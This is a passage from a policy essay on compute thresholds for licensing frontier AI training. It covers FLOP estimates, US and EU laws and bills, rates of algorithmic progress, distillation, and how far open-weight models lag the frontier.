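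Legislators have started to combine the two approaches. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses training compute to define a frontier model and then sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid these thresholds by splitting itself up.

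SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cap the share of computing power these companies may use for research and development. Such a cap would cover experiments that a licence for individual training runs would miss.

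Under the FRONTIER Act and SB 27, the stricter duties apply only to developers that meet every criterion. This spares small companies paperwork, which is sensible when the duty is to publish a safety plan, but it would be a mistake in a licence meant to prevent dangerous runs. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would not count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, whatever it trained. A licensing law should require an application from any developer that plans a run above the compute threshold, and could also cover the biggest spenders, whether or not they plan such a run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for rules under which meeting either criterion is enough, though they have different kinds of spending in mind.

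### How to calculate training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. It is the rule of thumb already applied to K2-Horizon. It leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. All of its 405 billion weights take part in every prediction, so

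6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, has 671 billion weights but is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
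| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Using the wrong value of N can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Entering all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵, which wrongly places the model above the lower threshold. Compute is also only a loose guide to ability. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

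Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, uses 104 billion weights per token. Its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4, about 32 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

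Officials can check a developer's compute figure by a second method that uses none of the same inputs. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the running time. An applicant who declares a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but has reserved 32,000 H100s for 90 days has booked about thirty times the computing power it says it needs. The applicant may have an innocent explanation, but inspectors can use the mismatch to decide what to investigate.

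The same arithmetic shows whom each threshold would affect. The figures below assume H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed and rented for three dollars an hour each. The same work would take fewer of the newer chips and probably less money.

| Threshold | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $210 million |
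| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | $2.1 billion |

At a threshold of 10²⁵, a licensing office would deal with many ordinary technology companies and some well-funded research institutes. Hiding 3,200 chips among the millions in commercial use is also much easier than hiding 32,000. At 10²⁷, the office would have very few applicants, and most of today's strong models would have needed no licence. A threshold of 10²⁶ seems the most workable for a law that makes unlicensed training a crime, because the runs it covers are still expensive and hard to hide.

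None of these numbers marks a point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) likewise argues that the current definitions lack a strong technical basis. It proposes that a federal agency write a new definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That could work for rules on finished models, but before training, officials would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

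Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. In a licensing system, a company that crosses the threshold would therefore have to apply for a licence, but crossing it would not be evidence for or against granting one.

A single threshold may also be wrong for some kinds of model, because models that work with different sorts of data use very different amounts of compute. Executive Order 14110 therefore had a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one.

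### What counts towards the total

The formula covers a single pass through the training text. Developing a model involves much more than that, and a developer close to the threshold has a strong incentive to argue that the rest shouldn't count towards it.

Reinforcement learning is the largest item. Suppose pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If later training makes up one per cent of the total, as it once typically did, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁵, which is under a threshold of 10²⁶. If it makes up 20 per cent, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, and California's SB 53 has nearly the same rule. A licensing law would also have to use the planned total. Otherwise the developer in this example could legally start without a licence and exceed the threshold near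 the end.

Counting reinforcement learning takes some care, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token costs about two operations per active weight, and learning from it costs the usual six. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts, then each token the model learns from costs

4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per active weight,

and more than half of that goes on writing. A developer that counted only the learning would report less than half the true figure.

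Restarts raise a similar question, since each of K2-Horizon's 40 rollbacks discarded some finished work. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such work should count, and whether a developer should count the compute spent on a new technique it tried on the model without success. Discarded work adds nothing to the finished model, but excluding it would encourage developers to label part of a run as a failure. Counting every operation is cruder but easier to audit, since an inspector can compare the total with the chips' running time.

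A recital of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, towards the new model's training total. This usually changes the total very little. A model with 100 billion active weights can write a trillion tokens for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is two per cent of the European threshold. The total omits the larger amount of compute used to train the model that wrote the data. Distillation can therefore give a new model much of an older one's ability without the older model's training compute being counted. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision to match California's law.

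Fine-tuning someone else's model is harder to classify. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and trains it for another 10²³ FLOP. The company has done a thousandth of the training that would normally require a licence, but it now has a model well above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act could be read as either counting the original run towards the company's total or leaving it out. The Act includes the original run, but also refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which may mean that the original run counts only for the company that carried it out.

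The European Commission chose a middle course in its guidelines of July 2025. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. In the example, that threshold would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would be far below it. This kind of rule suits a licensing law fairly well. It exempts thousands of small adaptations but prevents a developer from building a frontier model in a series of unlicensed steps, provided that the law counts the compute of successive modifications together. No compute threshold would stop someone from removing a model's safeguards, because that takes little compute.

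Developers could also avoid the threshold by merging models. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialists from the same base model and then combined them. If regulators counted the compute for each specialist separately, a developer could keep all five under the threshold and merge them into a model whose total training compute exceeded it. The total should therefore include all training that contributed to the final weights, with the shared pre-training counted once.

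Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee worse problems if models keep learning after release, because every conversation might then have to count as training under the law. They also imagine a licensed model discovering a much more efficient architecture, which its developer could use to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would then have to decide whether the new model needs a licence because of where its design came from. They worry that states will answer such questions differently and that companies will arrange their accounts accordingly. A single national regulator could at least give one answer and change it quickly, but it would need staff who understand training well enough to know when that answer is out of date.

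### The laws and bills that use a compute threshold

Legislators have set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations in Europe and usually at 10²⁶ in the United States. The table shows the status of each rule in December 2026.

| Status | Law or bill | Compute threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption the developer can rebut | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model and reducing systemic risks |
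| In force | California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Disclosure duties, with the strictest rules only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| Enacted, in force from January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Largely the same as California |
| Enacted, in force from January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Largely the same, plus independent safety audits from 2028 |
| Revoked in January 2025 | Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ | Reporting training runs and safety tests to the government |
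| Proposed | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Above 10²⁶ | A federal testing programme |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act (2026) | Above 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and yearly audits for large developers, and outside assessments for very large ones |
| Proposed | California SB 27 (2026) | A past model above 10²⁵, plus $1 billion in yearly research spending | A cap on the share of compute used for research |
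| Proposed | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | 10²⁵ or more | An immediate pause, then a charter from a new federal department |

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The European law comes closest. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and development that stays inside a company. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but doesn't require a licence to train them. The release approvals that appeared in 2026 concern finished models. Some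 smaller country might have a training licence that has gone unnoticed, but almost all the companies that can afford a frontier run are American or Chinese.

The American state laws deliberately do not require developers to get permission. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies say. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Illinois has gone furthest, as the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), though audits of large developers do not begin until January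 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Gaps in the state laws would matter much more for a licence than they do for disclosure. New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A developer could avoid a state training licence by training elsewhere, so such a licence makes sense only at national level or above.

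The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would collect test results so that legislators can decide on later oversight. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a licence for auditors rather than developers. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to assess the very large developers, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. This would move some of the technical judgement out of government, which has few people able to make it. But the verifiers would depend on the goodwill of a handful of rich companies, so the bill requires the verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry.

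Lawmakers also have to decide who may change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its figure by regulation, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The department could therefore avoid covering too many companies as computing gets cheaper, but it could not respond to algorithmic progress, which requires a lower threshold.

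### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It hasn't become law. Of the bills in the table, it comes closest to requiring a licence to train.

The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would start by permanently banning the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. The summary defines this as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or as a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level department would supervise the destruction of any such system that existed.

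Below that level, the bill would first pause the development of advanced AI and then license it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means trained on at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would begin at once and last until the department had its full staff and had issued clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

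The threshold is low for a pause backed by prison sentences. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, took almost four times as much compute to train, and renting the chips for a run at the threshold would cost only about $21 million. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, which is true, since a developer could still train a model the size of K2-Horizon or DeepSeek-V3. But the pause would apply to many companies that aren't at the frontier.

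The sponsors argue that the industry has already admitted the danger. Sanders said that if its leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products, and he compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says none of the companies has done anything meaningful to back them up. Casar added that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

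The argument from the companies' promises supports a licence better than an immediate pause. Each company promised to stop under certain conditions but kept the right to judge whether those conditions had been met. Having an outside authority judge this instead would fix the conflict of interest. The bill, however, would first pause every developer, whether or not that developer's safeguards had failed.

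Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to how the bill is drafted. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, which is another of the listed characteristics. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models that people are using now. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

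These two objections are persuasive and reinforce each other. A developer often can't tell before training whether a model will show one of the listed traits. In criminal law, recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and substantial risk. Current models already show some of the traits, so almost anyone who trained a stronger one would know of the risk. The ban would therefore apply well before the department could consider an application. The charter system could hardly operate unless Congress narrowed the list or let the department grant exceptions.

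Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and said even some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill, but Schlangen notes that that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, but he opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before the sponsors had introduced the text. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He rejects a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure whether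 a system exceeds human ability, and fears that an authoritarian government could exploit its vague rules. He also thinks it gives too much attention to hypothetical dangers and too little to present ones.

The sponsors' bill would partly address foreign competition by making it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. But the domestic pause wouldn't wait for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry and elsewhere oppose it for that reason. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

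Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything beyond that only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. This is also a licence, and a strict one, because the developer has to prove its case and the authority can keep refusing. Unlike the permanent ban, it gives companies a reason to do the safety research needed to get permission. However, it sets no numerical threshold, so someone would have to judge before each run whether the planned model was likely to fall well below the frontier. For most developers, the quickest evidence would be how much compute they intended to use.

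## Estimating how fast public know-how weakens a threshold

A compute threshold is fixed in law, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that this makes training licences unworkable. Malicious developers won't apply for a licence, so the government would have to find their runs by monitoring data centres. As chips and algorithms improve, a model of a given ability costs less to train, so officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. Eventually there would be too many capable developers to police. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing could gain a few years at most.

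Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples were weak evidence about the frontier. One was Falcon, an open language model that took 384 Nvidia A100 chips 60 days to train. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, that was about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a four-hundredth of the usual American threshold. The other came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an average of only 1.7-fold a year. Later evidence from language models supports their argument better.

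### The decay formula

Suppose algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor g each year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will then take

C₀ ÷ gᵗ

operations after t years, and the requirement falls by a factor of k in

t = ln k ÷ ln g

years. A tenfold gap therefore closes in 2.1 years at g = 3 and in one year at g = 10. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the slower case. At g = 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

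The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and gives the years until it takes less.

| g | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 2.4 × 10²⁴ is enough (K2-Horizon's largest run) | Until one H100 can do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The last column is only arithmetic, since nobody knows whether methods can improve that far, but it marks the point at which compute controls stop working. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) expects compute controls to become infeasible once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. He notes that governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters well before then.

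Cheaper chips add to the problem by letting more developers reach the threshold, though they don't change what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. At g = 3, the cost of reaching a fixed capability therefore falls about 4.5-fold a year.

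### The best estimates of g

Nobody can observe g directly. One way to estimate it is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the least compute needed to reach it falls as new models are released. This method takes few assumptions but usually relies on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version could turn a fivefold drop in compute between two models released a month apart into a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

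The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, date and capability to hundreds of AI models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that g was about 2.8. Their method assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho accepts that correcting for this might show that progress was as much as nine times slower than his team estimated.

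Most other estimates are also in the low single digits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho reports that comparisons of particular models imply a g of 2 to 5. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

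*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher 2025) gives much higher estimates. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly later developers matched a capability with less compute. This "catch-up" rate includes gains from reinforcement learning and distillation from stronger models, which most older estimates leave out. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average of 57. A critic objected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. A more worrying problem is that the estimates for single capability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent chance of falling between 2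 and 200.

Ho's best guess for g, which also counts all training after pre-training, is 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He finds that number hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at g = 10 DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. Ho suspects that better training data account for much of the gain. If he is right, publication matters less than it seems, because laboratories guard their data recipes most closely.

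A licensing body should care most about the catch-up rate, because it wants to know when someone without a licence can match a licensed model's abilities. That makes 10 a reasonable planning figure for g, and a regime that works only if g is 3 is very risky. Scores on well-known tests probably overstate the rate somewhat, because developers train their models to do well on those tests.

### The price of using a model

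News reports often quote a different and usually steeper decline. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of this kind, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

These figures measure what customers pay to run a model, which also depends on chip prices, competition and the model's size. The price can fall even while training compute rises. If a developer halves a model's size and trains it on four times as much text, training takes twice as much compute, but generating each token of an answer takes about half as much. Cheaper use lets more people benefit from or misuse an existing model but doesn't help anyone train a new one, so a licensing body shouldn't use 13 as its value of g.

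### Why published methods may help small developers less

The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the past gains. They trained small language models, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute a model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

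The team then compared LSTMs with Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, at sizes from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy target the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the 2023 level, and combined the result with their other estimates:

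| Source of the gain, at 2023 compute levels | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 |
| Training on more text relative to the model's size | 3.7 |
| All improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. A model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only 20-fold from better algorithms. The paper puts the gain from better hardware over ten years at 32-fold, so a very small developer may have benefited more from hardware than from algorithms.

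This helps a regulator, because a team that copies every published method but can't afford a large run gets only part of the benefit. Limits on large runs could also reduce g. An invention that helps only at scale shows little benefit in a small experiment, so developers may need large runs to discover it. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

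I would not rest a law on the finding yet, a cautious legislator might say, and the experiments give some grounds for that caution.

Epoch AI points out that the study's experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the conclusions depend on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost 8,000 times higher than the point the curves are extended to. The study also covers inventions only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and didn't test the effect of better data.

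The benefit to regulators is also uneven. Everyone already uses Transformers, so the need for scale will hold small developers back only if the next important inventions also depend on scale. Even then, a developer working just under 10²⁶ FLOP would get nearly the full benefit of those inventions. A method that works best at scale also saves the most compute on the capabilities that used to need the most, which are the ones a licence is meant to cover.

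### Distillation, further training and longer thinking

A developer can also catch up by using somebody else's finished model, for example through distillation. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of that model's training compute, according to Epoch AI.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said this made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper. They named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after both, so the list must refer partly to later versions or contain mistakes.

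Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from its original architecture, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). The commentary adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved even after American companies had tightened their defences. That is weak evidence against distillation, because Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier. But *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* also concludes that distillation explains at most a small part of K3's performance, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and architecture. The size of distillation's effect remains disputed. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so outsiders can't distil one that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

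Further training of open-weight models skips the most expensive stage. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. The main difference, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Any company with enough chips and skill could have tried the same, because K3's weights had been public since July. If, for example, the original run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the extra training added a quarter as much, the addition would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twentieth of the usual American threshold and below the European limit of a third of the original run.

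More compute at the time of use can make up for less in training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If it solves a programming task in 5 per cent of attempts, and a test can recognise a correct solution, 60 independent attempts succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The method works much less well where nobody can check the answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models use much more computation per answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) raises the possibility, without measuring it, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that relies on repeated attempts. Barnett notes that regulators may still have an advantage if dangerous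 uses need a great deal of computation, because those uses may be feasible only on large clusters that officials already monitor.

### How far open-weight models lag

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones reflects the combined effect of all these routes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model that scored as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

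Other measurements give longer lags, especially in hacking:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index between January and May 2026.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found lags of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.
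- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

Some of the differences come from timing. Epoch published its cybersecurity figure on 16 October, before K3.1 Pro existed, while Raschka's figure depends on that model. His lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The choice of test also matters. Models can score higher on public tests because developers prepared for them or because the questions leaked into the training text, so private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. Hacking is also a narrower skill than a general index measures, and Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. That can't explain Epoch's earlier result, but it will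 affect later ones, and someone who has the weights may be able to restore the ability with further training.

All these lags are measured against models on sale. Laboratories have stronger models in private, so the true distance to the frontier is longer.

Differences in compute alone would lead one to expect lags of this general size. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If each operation also becomes g times as productive, the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of 5g a year. A developer with equally good methods but only one k-th of the compute is then

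ln k ÷ ln(5g)

years behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With k = 10, the formula predicts a lag of about ten months at g = 3 and seven months at g = 10. The lags on private tests and in hacking are close to that, while those on general indices are shorter. Distillation and preparation for familiar tests could both explain the difference. The comparison is crude, though, because total spending is not the same as the compute in one training run, and neither company makes the leading open-weight model.

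A threshold may still be working when the lag is short, since the follower may have used enough compute to need a licence. Kimi K3 is more troubling because, by a rough estimate, its pre-training took only around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, its developer got within about three months of the best public models with a fifth of the compute needed to reach a 10²⁶ FLOP licensing threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

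The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary of her case, more training compute doesn't reliably mean more risk, and thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. GPT-5, a later example, took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model.

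Heim (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, which he later developed into a paper with Leonie Koessler. Like Bommasani and colleagues, he values compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training. He adds that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and that it is hard to game. A developer can make a model do worse on a particular test without changing much else, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model.

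Hooker and Heim disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor measure of danger, but Heim's argument doesn't require it to be a good one. However, Heim was writing about duties such as reporting and testing, and a licence depends much more on compute as a filter. If a dangerous model falls below a reporting threshold, officials lose information they might still get elsewhere, whereas if it falls below a licensing threshold, its training is legal and they can't refuse it. Hooker's critique is therefore a stronger argument against licences than against the laws now in force.

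Heim also questioned whether thresholds need to change as algorithms improve. For a licence, the answer depends on its purpose. If the government wants to keep a particular capability out of unlicensed hands, the threshold has to fall by a factor of g each year. If it wants to examine only the most advanced models, the threshold could stay the same or even rise.

### Delay or a lasting gap

A licence requirement can only delay unlicensed developers from reaching a particular dangerous capability. Suppose the capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and the law requires a licence above 10²⁶. Unlicensed developers could legally reach it in about two years at g = 3 and in one year at g = 10, or sooner if they can distil a licensed model. Narayanan and Kapoor's "few years" was, if anything, too long. The government could extend the delay by lowering the threshold, but at g = 10 the threshold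 would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ within two years. A run of that size takes 320 H100s for 90 days and about $2 million in rent, so officials would soon face the policing problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

Their argument overlooks the gap between licensed and unlicensed developers, which can last much longer. Suppose licensed developers increase their training compute fivefold each year, while unlicensed developers have equally good methods but stay at a fixed compute threshold. After two years, the licensed developers have 25 times as much compute. By the same formula as before, the unlicensed developers are then about 14 months behind at g = 3 and ten months behind at g = 10, and the lag keeps growing. Gundlach's results suggest that the lag could be even longer, while distillation would shorten it.

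How much protection a ten-month lead gives depends on the danger. It would be very useful in cybersecurity, where defenders with licensed models could find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models discovered them. It would be little help against a pandemic virus if the weaker models were already good enough to design one.

A government can both delay dangerous capabilities and keep licensed companies ahead of unlicensed ones only if it keeps granting licences. If it refuses every application, dangerous capabilities still arrive later than they otherwise would have, but unlicensed companies catch up with licensed ones at the threshold. If only the United States refused every application, foreign developers could keep going. Based on the measured lags, Chinese companies would reach the level at which American ones had stopped within three to ten months. They might take somewhat longer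 because they would have no newer American models to distil.

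## Using data-centre permits to limit training

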